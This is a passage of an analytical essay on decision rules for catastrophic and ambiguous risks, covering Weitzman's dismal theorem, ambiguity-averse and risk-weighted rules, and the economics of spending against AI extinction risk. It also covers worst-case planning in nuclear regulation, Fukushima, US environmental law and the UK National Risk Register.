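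Weitzman describes his result as a "generalized precautionary principle" for risks with no clear limit. The result follows from expected value theory, without any added rule about catastrophes or unclear probabilities.

Weitzman thought climate change was such a risk partly because warming causes further warming. Farber compares this feedback to a microphone near a loudspeaker, where turning the volume down slightly helps a little but turning it up slightly can produce a shriek. In Weitzman's formula, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 1.2/(1 − g) °C, where g is the strength of the feedback. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the warming from 2.4 to 4 °C, but raising it another 0.2, to 0.9, increases the warming to 12 °C. Weitzman used 22 published studies, and an allowance for carbon that warming itself would release, to estimate the chance of more than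 10 °C at about 5 per cent and of more than 20 °C at about 1 per cent. He called these figures "unbelievably crude". Scientists have since narrowed the range. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it very likely that a doubling would cause between 2 and 5 °C of warming, not counting the slower feedbacks that Weitzman included.

### Nordhaus's reply and Weitzman's answer

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, responded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He identifies two in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010): the tail must be fat enough, and the value of extra consumption must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero.

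He thinks the second condition leads to absurd choices. Suppose deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original assumption, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

To test the first condition, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half occurred in 1.1 per cent of cases. The tail was fat, but the expected value would become infinite only if η were at least about 4, which is more risk aversion than economists normally observe. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because countries that collapsed in those years could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid, which would not be possible in a global collapse. The data also cover only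 past experience, and Weitzman argues that little can be learned from such data about events outside that range.

Nordhaus also used evidence from ancient ice to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12 °C of warming, which would rule out an infinite expected loss. Weitzman had already answered this kind of argument in his original paper by saying that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much harm temperatures near that limit would do.

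Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about how to combine the 22 studies. Weitzman averaged the studies' own upper limits. Nordhaus objected that if the studies provide independent evidence about the same quantity, together they should narrow the range. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman replied that most climate scientists would regard the studies as rival models rather than repeated measurements, and rival models do not narrow the range in this way. He added that even if Nordhaus's method cut the chance of exceeding 6.4 °C from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, the result would still be disturbing.

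Weitzman mainly answered that his case never depended on the infinity. Anyone can remove it by cutting off the tail, but the recommended policy then depends on where they make the cut. He also compared the dispute to advice about fire insurance. If one expert says a homeowner needs full cover and an equally credible expert says it is unnecessary, the homeowner should not toss a coin, because being wrongly uninsured is much worse than being wrongly insured. The comparison works for a house, where the premium and the possible loss are both limited. But if the loss is unlimited, any probability above zero would justify the precaution, as with the infinite harms of Taleb and colleagues. The most pessimistic expert would then decide every policy, however few people believed that expert.

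Nordhaus also argues that even if the loss is unlimited, the theorem cannot show which policy is best, because it contains no policies. For example, if no available measure could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, those strikes should not affect the choice between measures, however much they add to the expected loss.

He also suggests a practical check. Suppose planners decide how far from a fault line people may build by considering only earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and arrive at 100 metres. They can then repeat the calculation, including rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the distance levels off, they can safely ignore even rarer ones. If it keeps rising, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, they have the problem that Weitzman describes. Nordhaus concluded that no one had yet found such a case, but that analysts should keep looking for one.

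### Sunstein's intermediate position

Cass Sunstein prefers cost-benefit analysis for ordinary regulation but, as Farber notes, accepts that catastrophic risks may be different. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), he proposes a series of increasingly strict rules for them. The mildest only requires officials to count the full expected value of unlikely disasters, including the knock-on effects on society, because people often neglect dangers they have never experienced. A stricter rule adds a margin of safety, much as homeowners pay more for insurance than they would lose on average without it.

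Where harm is irreversible and officials may learn more later, Sunstein would pay extra to keep the option of preventing it. Climate change fits this description. Weitzman cites estimates that about a fifth of the carbon dioxide people add to the air will still be there after 1,000 years, so a government that waits for better evidence cannot simply undo the effects of waiting. But Sunstein points out that precautions can be irreversible too, as when a country spends heavily on equipment that turns out to be useless.

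Sunstein reserves maximin for rare cases in which nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic and the cost of avoiding it is bearable. These conditions resemble Gardiner's, but Sunstein treats them as an exception to cost-benefit analysis. His approach is hard to apply when one expert offers a probability and another says that no one can know it, because officials must decide which expert is right before they know which rule to use.

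### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Expected value has a different problem when probabilities are extremely small. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky devised in 2007, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an astronomical number of people if you refuse. You are almost certain the stranger is lying. But if you think there is one chance in 10^15 that the threat is real, and it covers 10^18 people, the expected loss from refusing is 1,000 lives. One reply is that the threat becomes less believable as the number of people grows. That works if the probability falls at least as fast as the number rises, but it is hard to see what guarantees this.

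Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the problem does not depend on expected value theory. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades the reward is 10^50,000 years, but the chance of receiving it is less than 1 in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

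Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must have one of three unattractive features. Under a "reckless" theory, it is better to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Under a "timid" theory, it is sometimes wrong to accept a tiny extra risk, no matter how much larger the reward becomes. Under the remaining theories, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

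The same choice arises for losses. A reckless government would accept a million certain deaths to remove a one-in-10^30 chance of a large enough disaster. A timid one might refuse to reduce a possible disaster from a trillion deaths to a billion if doing so made the disaster very slightly more likely. A government that gives up the third principle can make a series of choices that leads back to where it started, like the officials in Stefánsson's argument.

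Under expected value theory, the choice between recklessness and timidity depends on whether there is a limit to how bad things can get. With a limit, the mugger's threat and the losses in Weitzman's tail eventually stop growing in importance. But Beckstead and Thomas doubt there is one, because an extra life of suffering does not seem less bad when many others are already suffering. A limit would also mean that events far away in space and time that no one can influence could change which action is best today. Without a limit, they argue, any chance of an infinite gain, however small, would outweigh any finite gain.

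Another response is to ignore very small probabilities. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, this protects people from Pascal's mugging. But many ignored risks can add up to a serious one, which is the same weakness Stefánsson found in thresholds for catastrophic risk.

All these solutions have drawbacks, but many real decisions do not require choosing between them. The paradox matters most when the probability is around 1 in 10^21. When experts disagree about whether a risk is 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, and the possible loss is finite, an ordinary expected-value calculation can still be useful.

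### What to pay for a lower risk of extinction from AI

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even without counting the vast number of people who might live in the distant future. They think democracies could not base policy on counting those people, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

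The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, does the calculation for AI. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. But money may not remove the whole risk, so Jones builds a model with these baseline assumptions:

- AI will be developed, and carries a single 1 per cent risk of human extinction that arrives after ten years.
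- Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The rest of an average person's life is worth 180 years of present consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

In this model, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The best policy changes considerably when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

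| Change to the baseline | Best annual spending (per cent of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The initial risk is 0.5 per cent | 8.3 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Future people count, and are as numerous as people today | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including initial risks from 0 to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, or roughly $7,000 a year for each American. But in about a third of the simulations the best level was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the best level in Jones's equations is zero when the initial risk is below about a quarter of 1 per cent.

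The weakest assumption is how much the spending would reduce the risk. Jones has no data on this and tries a wide range of values. The model also leaves out the option of not developing the technology.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask what a planner acting for humanity would do about AI that could do all economically valuable work better than people. The planner would pay heavily to reduce the risk of extinction and, if the risk could not be brought to zero, might prefer not to develop such AI at all. If there is no limit to how valuable growing wealth can become, the gains from AI could outweigh the risk, but the planner would still pay a great deal for safety.

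Growiec and Prettner collect other people's estimates rather than choosing a probability themselves. The estimates range from below 0.01 per cent, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95 per cent, from Yudkowsky, and mostly cover the rest of this century rather than ten years. If LeCun's figure replaced the 1 per cent in Jones's baseline, the best amount to spend would be nothing.

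## Acting on several probabilities at once

The expected value rule needs a single probability for each outcome, but when experts disagree, a decision-maker usually has several and no agreed way to choose among them. Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023) notes that if three plausible climate models give different probabilities for a drastic rise in sea level, climate scientists will generally report the range rather than the average. Several decision rules can use a range like this.

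Suppose a project is worth 5 if it goes well and −100 if it causes a catastrophe, while waiting is worth 0. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of proceeding is 5(1 − p) − 100p, or 5 − 105p, which is positive as long as p is below about 4.8 per cent. Three experts put p at 0.1, 2 and 8 per cent, which makes the expected value of proceeding +4.9, +2.9 and −3.4 respectively. If the decision-maker uses the simple average of the estimates, 3.37 per cent, the expected value is about +1.5, so under the expected value rule the decision-maker should proceed.

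### Extra weight for the worst estimate

Many people prefer known probabilities to unclear ones, a preference called ambiguity aversion. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 balls, with 30 red and the other 60 black or yellow in unknown proportions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that red is likelier than black and the second implies the reverse.

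In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a rule that fits these choices, maxmin expected utility. The value of an option f is

V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], taken over all P in C,

where u measures how good each outcome is and C is a set of probability assignments. A follower of the rule works out an option's expected utility on every assignment in the set, keeps the lowest figure, and picks the option whose lowest figure is highest. If winning $100 counts as 1, the bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet on black is worth 0, because there may be no black balls. "Black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" only 1/3.

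Under maxmin expected utility, proceeding has a value of −3.4 given the three experts' estimates, so the decision-maker waits. The rule is less extreme than maximin because it would allow the decision-maker to proceed once the highest estimate fell below 4.8 per cent.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences fit this rule exactly when they satisfy a short list of conditions. The most distinctive is that if two options are equally good, a gamble between them with known odds is at least as good as either. The theorem derives the set C from the person's preferences, so filling C with every expert's estimate is a further choice that the theorem does not require.

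Always siding with the most pessimistic expert may seem excessive. The weighted version of the rule averages the worst and best estimates:

V(f) = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility).

If α is 1, this is maxmin expected utility again. (Some writers, including Buchak, put α on the best estimate instead.) In the example, proceeding is worth −3.4α + 4.9(1 − α), which is negative once α exceeds about 0.59. With only two possible outcomes, this amounts to using a single probability between 0.1 and 8 per cent. An official with an α of 0.7 values the project at about −0.9, and so does a complete pessimist whose highest estimate is 5.6 per cent. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) makes the related point that the weight and the set of estimates cannot always be inferred separately from people's choices. An agency that says it gives the worst case "some weight" therefore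 tells us little unless it also states its range of estimates.

The weighted rule does not use the middle expert's estimate. Ellsberg suggested a different rule, which mixes the expected utility under the best available estimate with the lowest expected utility and weights the former by the decision-maker's confidence in that estimate. If the best estimate is the average of 3.37 per cent, the decision-maker should proceed only if that confidence is above about 0.7.

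Under the smooth rule of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, every estimate counts:

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])].

Here π stands for one estimate of the probabilities, and μ gives the weight of each estimate. The decision-maker calculates the expected utility under each estimate, applies the function φ to it, and averages the results using the weights. If φ is a straight line, this is the same as using the weighted average of the estimates. If φ flattens as expected utility rises, bad results under a pessimist's estimate count for more than equally good results under an optimist's. The rule separates how unclear the evidence is from how much the decision-maker minds the lack of clarity. But it requires a weight for each expert, and the parties to a dispute may be unable to agree on the weights. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026)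 adopts the weighted rule partly because that rule needs only the set of estimates.

### Extra weight for the worst outcome

Lara Buchak's own rule departs from expected value at a different point. Suppose an option's outcomes, from worst to best, are x₁ to xₙ. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x₁) + the sum, for i from 2 to n, of r(probability of getting at least xᵢ) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)).

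The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting it. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an uncertain improvement gets less weight than its probability. At the average estimate, the project has a 96.63 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and squaring this gives 93.38 per cent. Proceeding is then worth −100 + 0.9338 × 105, or about −2, so the decision-maker waits. With this r, the highest acceptable risk falls from 4.8 to about 2.4 per cent.

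Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, holds that people may reasonably differ in how they weigh guarding against bad outcomes against keeping a chance of very good ones. Nobody knows what balance future people would prefer. She argues that anyone deciding for people whose attitudes are unknown should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. For example, a carpool driver who finds the rear seat belts broken needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late.

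Buchak illustrates the effect with invented figures for people living in the future. If governments let emissions continue, there is a 5 per cent chance of an outcome worth −10,000 and a 95 per cent chance of one worth 500. If they limit emissions, the chance of disaster falls to 1 per cent, but the outcome is otherwise worth 0. Expected utility is −25 if emissions continue and −100 if they are limited, so it favours letting them continue. With r(p) = p^2.5, which gives the worse half of the possibilities nearly five times the weight of the better half, the values become about −764 and −248, and the rule favours limiting emissions. Buchak thinks this r is close to the limit of reasonable caution, though she calls her figures speculative. She considers maximin unreasonable because it gives the better possibilities no weight. Her rule also satisfies the conditions in Peterson's theorems, provided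 that r always rises with p.

### Is precaution about risk or about ambiguity?

These rules can justify paying special attention to the worst case in two ways. Under ambiguity aversion, people should decide as if unclear probabilities were unfavourable, while risk avoidance applies even when the probabilities are clear. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak argues that risk avoidance is preferable because it correctly identifies the ethical facts that should matter to supporters of the precautionary principle. This seems to mean that they should care about how badly people could fare, whether or not anyone is sure of the odds.

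To test the argument, suppose first that all three experts agree on 3.37 per cent. There is then no ambiguity, so a decision-maker who is averse only to ambiguity proceeds. One who follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² still waits. Anyone who thinks that a one-in-thirty chance of catastrophe calls for caution, even when that probability is well established, should prefer Buchak's rule.

Next, suppose a familiar process carries a known 4 per cent risk of the catastrophe, and a new safeguard would change the risk to somewhere between 1 and 5 per cent, with an average estimate of 3 per cent. A follower of maxmin expected utility keeps the familiar process, because the safeguard's highest estimate, 5 per cent, is worse than 4. A decision-maker who applies Buchak's rule to the average adopts the safeguard. This case also supports Buchak's position, because ambiguity aversion can lead people to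 keep a known danger rather than adopt a promising but unproven remedy.

But the third variation counts against Buchak. Suppose the experts' estimates are 0.1, 0.3 and 5 per cent, which average 1.8 per cent. Under her rule the decision-maker should proceed, even with r(p) = p^2.5, while under maxmin expected utility they should wait. Buchak's rule would give the same answer if all three experts had said 1.8 per cent, so when it is applied to the average, the disagreement itself makes no difference. Many supporters of precaution think it should, and the Rio and Wingspread texts are both about incomplete science, not known risks.

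Risk avoidance therefore explains why catastrophe deserves extra weight, but not how to act when experts disagree about its probability. In 2019 Buchak listed such disagreement as an open question. She suggested that precaution would still follow if many of the models or individuals put the risk above some threshold. With r(p) = p², only one of the original three experts puts the risk high enough to justify waiting, but with r(p) = p^2.5 the threshold drops to about 1.9 per cent and two of them do.

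Buchak points out that the two attitudes are independent, so a decision-maker can also hold both. One way to combine them is to apply her rule to each expert's estimate and then take a weighted average of the worst and best results. With r(p) = p², proceeding is worth −11.1 on the highest estimate and +4.8 on the lowest, so the decision-maker waits once the weight on the worst result exceeds about 0.3, instead of 0.59.

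### Plans that do tolerably in many futures

All of these calculations take the list of options as given. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, focuses more on improving that list. Analysts run a proposed plan through a computer model many times, varying the assumptions that people dispute. They look for combinations of assumptions under which the plan fails badly, change the plan to guard against them, and test it again. They aim for a plan that does tolerably in a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. People don't have to agree on probabilities before the analysis starts, but someone still has to judge at the end whether the remaining dangers justify further precautions.

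Suppose the three experts' client can run the project on a small scale, for a gain of 2 or a loss of 20.

| | Estimate of 0.1 per cent | Estimate of 2 per cent | Estimate of 8 per cent | Average estimate | Buchak's rule, r(p) = p², at the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed in full | 4.9 | 2.9 | −3.4 | 1.5 | −2.0 |
| Proceed on a small scale | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

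The small project is better than waiting under every expert's estimate. Maxmin expected utility and Buchak's rule, which both favoured waiting, now favour the small project. Expected value at the average estimate still favours the full project, but only by about 0.2, so the choice of rule matters much less. The method works only if such an option exists. If the danger comes from doing the project at all, a smaller version may be just as dangerous.

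Dividing resources between approaches can have a similar effect. In one of Buchak's examples, a donor has $200 for two charities, and each $100 does either one or two units of good. Suppose exactly one of the charities does two units per $100, but nobody knows which. Giving all the money to one charity does either two or four units of good, while splitting it equally does three for certain. If the chance that a given charity is the better one could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, the worst expected result of giving it everything is 2.2 units, so an ambiguity-averse donor splits the money.

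Info-gap analysis, a related method, has been applied to the attempt to save the Sumatran rhino. Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, recounts that scientists in 1987 compared options including moving the animals, creating a new reserve and breeding them in captivity. They asked experts for the probabilities of poaching, habitat loss and other hazards, and ranked the options by expected utility. Captive breeding came first, and policymakers adopted it, with disastrous results. Captive breeding was especially vulnerable to accidents in the captive population, so its ranking depended heavily on an estimate of that risk, which could easily be too low.

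In 2005 Regan and colleagues analysed the choice again with the info-gap method. They asked how wrong the estimates could be before each option failed to meet a minimum standard, rather than which option was best if the estimates were right. The case shows why it is useful to ask how wrong estimates could be, but it doesn't show that the info-gap method would have saved the animals. The bad outcome doesn't prove that the original choice was a bad gamble, and Regan's group was working with hindsight.

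Which option is more robust depends on the minimum standard. If the client in the example requires an expected value of at least 0, the full project meets that standard at any risk up to 4.8 per cent, but waiting meets it whatever the risk is, so waiting is more robust. If the client requires at least +1, waiting always fails, while the full project passes at any risk up to 3.8 per cent. People who disagree about caution may therefore end up disagreeing about the standard instead.

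Sprenger proposes that policymakers treat robustness across models as part of precaution. He considers it cautious enough to accept a hazard if models built in different ways indicate that it may be negligible. His example is an influential 1991 analysis in which Nordhaus found that only high estimates of climate damage justified substantial cuts in emissions. Sprenger thinks that basing policy on this model alone would have been incautious even if it had been the best available. Later studies, such as the economist Nicholas Stern's, reached the opposite conclusion. The project fails this test because one of the three experts does not consider the risk negligible. The test works less well when waiting is also hazardous, because there may be no option that is safe according to all the models.

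### Paying to avoid information

People who follow these rules may sometimes pay to avoid learning something. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) prove this under very general assumptions in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*. The result is easiest to see with maxmin expected utility.

Suppose Ann has two tickets. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and the other pays $100 if there is life on a certain distant planet. She has almost no evidence about the planet and considers any probability of life from 10 to 90 per cent. She values the heads ticket at $50 and the life ticket at $10. Someone offers to tell her whether the two "match", meaning that the coin landed heads and there is life, or it landed tails and there is none. If they match, the heads ticket wins exactly when there is life, and if they don't, it wins exactly when there is no life. Either answer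 would make the heads ticket depend on the planet, so Ann would then value it at only $10, the same as the life ticket.

Suppose the heads ticket also carries a $1 fee, and after hearing the news Ann may exchange it for a life ticket without a fee. She would make the exchange, because $10 is more than $9. But before the news she much prefers the heads ticket. She foresees the exchange, so she pays another dollar to avoid both the news and the offer, even though she could have saved that dollar by listening and refusing the exchange.

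If Ann does not look ahead, she loses money by changing her plans midway. She first trades a life ticket and a $1 bonus for the heads ticket with its fee. After the news, she trades that for a life ticket with no bonus, which leaves her a dollar worse off than when she started.

The proof does not depend on maxmin expected utility. Elga and Gustafsson assume that people can rank all their options consistently, that they ignore possibilities the evidence has ruled out, and that a small enough penalty will not reverse a strict preference. They conclude that ambiguity aversion is irrational if being open to this kind of loss is a sign of irrationality, which they acknowledge many philosophers have disputed.

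One reply is resolute choice, which means making a plan and keeping to it. A resolute Ann would listen to the news and refuse the exchange, because that was the best plan at the start. Buchak has used this reply to defend her own rule, since risk avoidance can also make people change their plans. But it is hard to explain why Ann should keep to a plan when she now prefers something else. Institutions may find it easier than individuals do to keep to a plan. A regulator can announce how it will respond to each possible result of a study before the study begins, though it may then be slow to respond to a result it did not foresee.

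If the order in which information will arrive is fixed, theorists can also repair maxmin expected utility by enlarging the set of probabilities so that the best initial plan remains the best later. In Ann's case, however, the enlarged set makes the coin as ambiguous as the planet from the beginning. She stops paying to avoid the news only because she no longer prefers the heads ticket.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, gives up more of the theory. He agrees with critics that ambiguity aversion does not make Ellsberg's choices rational. In his view, people facing ambiguity should aim for robustness. Because what counts as robust depends on the other options available, he thinks they may legitimately violate the usual standards of consistency. This view suits robust decision making, whose users need an acceptable plan, not a complete ranking of the options. It is less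 helpful for judging whether a particular sequence of choices was a mistake.

For public decisions, refusing information is probably the more serious of the two problems. Few officials will be offered tickets like Ann's, but an agency might well decline a free study because it expects the results to make its choice harder to defend.

### Which estimates to let in

As with maximin in the case of the dying lake, leaving out one opinion can reverse the choice under maxmin expected utility. Without the expert who said 8 per cent, the worst estimate would be 2 per cent and the project would go ahead. If 99 experts said 0.1 per cent and one said 8, the average would be about 0.18 per cent and expected value would strongly favour proceeding. Someone following maxmin expected utility would still wait, so a group that wanted to block the project would need to find only one credible expert with a high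 enough estimate.

The weighted rule reduces this influence but doesn't remove it. Optimists can also shift the result less than pessimists can, since no probability can be lower than zero. If the most optimistic expert lowered their estimate from 0.1 per cent to zero, the best expected value would rise by only 0.1. If the most pessimistic expert raised theirs from 8 to 16 per cent, the worst expected value would fall by 8.4.

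Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 that people should first judge how reliable each estimate is, discard those below a chosen standard, and apply maxmin expected utility to the rest. In their example, someone betting on a tennis match who knows that the players are evenly matched can discard the estimate that the first has almost no chance of winning, but someone who knows nothing about the players cannot, and should be warier of betting on either. This gives a reason for excluding an estimate other than disliking its consequences. Better evidence also narrows the range of estimates, so research can make a cautious decision-maker more willing to act. But if the 8 per cent estimate is close to the chosen standard, a slight change in the standard will decide whether the project goes ahead.

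Insurers face this problem because they have to price hurricane and flood coverage when the science is uncertain. *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* calls the industry an especially interesting test case for these theories, but identifies only one earlier study that explicitly applied a rule for ambiguity to insurers' own decisions.

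## Planning for a credible worst case

Emergency planners and safety engineers can often prepare for a disaster without agreeing on its exact probability. They choose a credible worst case, which is the worst outcome that still passes a stated test of plausibility, and plan for it. A hospital preparing for power cuts, for example, mainly needs to know how long its generators must run. If one engineer puts the chance of a three-day blackout at 2 per cent and another at 10 per cent, they can still order the same amount of fuel. Insurers, however, cannot price hurricane cover without estimating how likely hurricanes are.

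The method also lets organisations that depend on each other plan around the same figures. Unlike maximin, it excludes scenarios below a plausibility threshold, so decisions don't all depend on far-fetched disasters. But planners have to make judgements about probability to set both the threshold and the budget, since no hospital stores enough fuel for every possible blackout. The scenario also has to call for preparations similar to those needed for what eventually happens.

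### From the maximum credible accident to probabilities

In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission had to regulate nuclear reactors with no history of accidents to learn from. According to a *Book review* of Thomas Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*, its staff tried to think of the worst accident that might realistically happen to a reactor, then asked designers to prove that the public would be safe even then. Engineers called this worst case the "maximum credible accident", a phrase that remained common in the industry until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, according to Mounfield's *Safety issues siting nuclear power plants*. Regulators came to prefer "design-basis accident", meaning an accident a plant must be able to withstand. The newer term doesn't imply that nothing worse could credibly happen.

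For most American reactors, the standard worst case was a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. *The Commercial Demand is Born* describes how Clifford Beck, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, drafted rules on where companies could build reactors. He started from the amount of radioactive material in the core, estimated how the weather would spread it, and calculated the dose to people nearby. That dose determined the size of the area around the reactor where nobody could live and of the thinly populated zone beyond it.

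Beck assumed that the containment building would hold. In a 1957 study, the commission itself had estimated that a severe accident could kill up to 3,400 people if the building failed. The accident that regulators called credible was one that the industry could design for. If they had used the 1957 case instead, they could hardly have approved reactors anywhere near a city.

In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer objected that design-basis accidents were arbitrary. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that he proposed analysing a range of accidents, each with its probability and consequences. He drew a limit curve on which larger releases of radioactive iodine had to be less likely. Engineers could estimate the probabilities with fault trees, diagrams that trace how failures of individual parts combine into an accident. But data were scarce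 and some mishaps were unforeseen, so the overall estimates could be badly wrong. The American Nuclear Society notes that engineers at first used them only to compare designs.

The commission's Reactor Safety Study applied the technique to whole plants in 1975. It estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than a large pipe break. Preparing for the large break had drawn attention away from these smaller, more likely accidents, and four years later a stuck valve and a series of human errors melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

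The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in 1975, now describes probabilistic assessment as one of its most powerful tools, but plants must still meet design-basis requirements. Probabilistic assessments can still omit scenarios. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, finds that analysts failed to properly anticipate several accidents and underrated cascades, in which one failure causes others. It also reports that some experts think reactors differ too much for anyone to assign a risk to a particular plant.

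### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the electricity grid, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded the site. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had planned for 5.7 metres. The water disabled almost all the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

The wave exceeded the plant's design basis, but experts had considered one that large. In 2002 a government panel warned that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-eastern coast. In 2008 the company's engineers calculated from this warning that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the panel's assumption, asked a civil engineering society to study it, and left the plant's defences as they were.

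Their doubts had some basis, since no such earthquake had been recorded directly off Fukushima. The mistake was to treat the disagreement as a reason to keep the old figure while the study went on. A higher sea wall would have been expensive, but watertight doors or a few generators on higher ground would have cost far less and been useful even if the panel was wrong. Further south, at Tokai, the operator had extended a sea wall after the local government published a higher tsunami estimate. The work was unfinished when the tsunami came, but enough generators survived to cool the reactor.

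Japan's nuclear safety guidelines had a similar gap. Designers did not have to plan for a long loss of all power, because workers could be expected to repair the lines or generators quickly. That assumption is reasonable for an isolated fault, but not for an earthquake and tsunami that destroy both at once. After the Fukushima accident, regulators in several countries required plants to keep portable pumps and generators for events more severe than the plants were designed to withstand.

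### The worst-case rule in American environmental law

American environmental law used worst cases to inform decisions, rather than to decide how large defences should be. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before major actions such as approving a port. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued a rule for cases where an agency could not obtain essential information or where obtaining it was exorbitantly expensive. The agency then had to include a worst-case analysis in its statement and indicate how likely the worst case was.

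Courts enforced the rule strictly. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), an appeals court told the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in Galveston Bay, Texas, although the Corps thought such a spill very unlikely. In another case that year, judges required the Bureau of Land Management to consider whether the herbicides it sprayed might cause cancer, although the bureau believed they were safe. Agencies complained that opponents could always imagine a worse case than the one analysed.

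In 1986 the council replaced the rule with one that required agencies to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the "reasonably foreseeable" effects. These could include unlikely catastrophes, provided that the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence and not on "pure conjecture". This threshold excludes idle speculation, but it also makes the rule weakest for the hazards that scientists understand least. If nobody has studied a hazard, an agency can truthfully report that there is no credible evidence of it.

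The Supreme Court upheld the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had issued a permit for a ski resort in Washington State, and an appeals court had demanded a worst-case analysis because the effects on a mule deer herd were uncertain. The justices unanimously reversed that decision. They held that the Act requires agencies' decisions to be informed but not necessarily wise, that it had never required worst-case analysis, and that the council had good reasons for dropping the requirement.

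The 1986 text allowed agencies to give catastrophes serious attention, but they did not always do so. The federal agency that leases the Gulf of Mexico for drilling began analyzing a catastrophic spill in its statements only after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010. In 2025 the council withdrew all its regulations under the Act, including the 1986 text, and left agencies to follow their own procedures. The Act still requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, but no government-wide regulation specifies how they should treat an unlikely catastrophe.

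### Britain's reasonable worst-case scenario

The UK government plans for national emergencies using a classified National Security Risk Assessment and a public version, the National Risk Register. For each risk, the responsible department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario". *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) defines this as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes".

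Internal guidance from 2019, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, required a scenario to be "challenging yet plausible". There generally had to be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it would happen in the next year. For deliberate attacks, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry one out and that the country was vulnerable to it.

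Officials then score each scenario on two scales. The 2026 scales are as follows.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2 per cent | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1 per cent | Limited |
| 3 | 1 to 5 per cent | Moderate |
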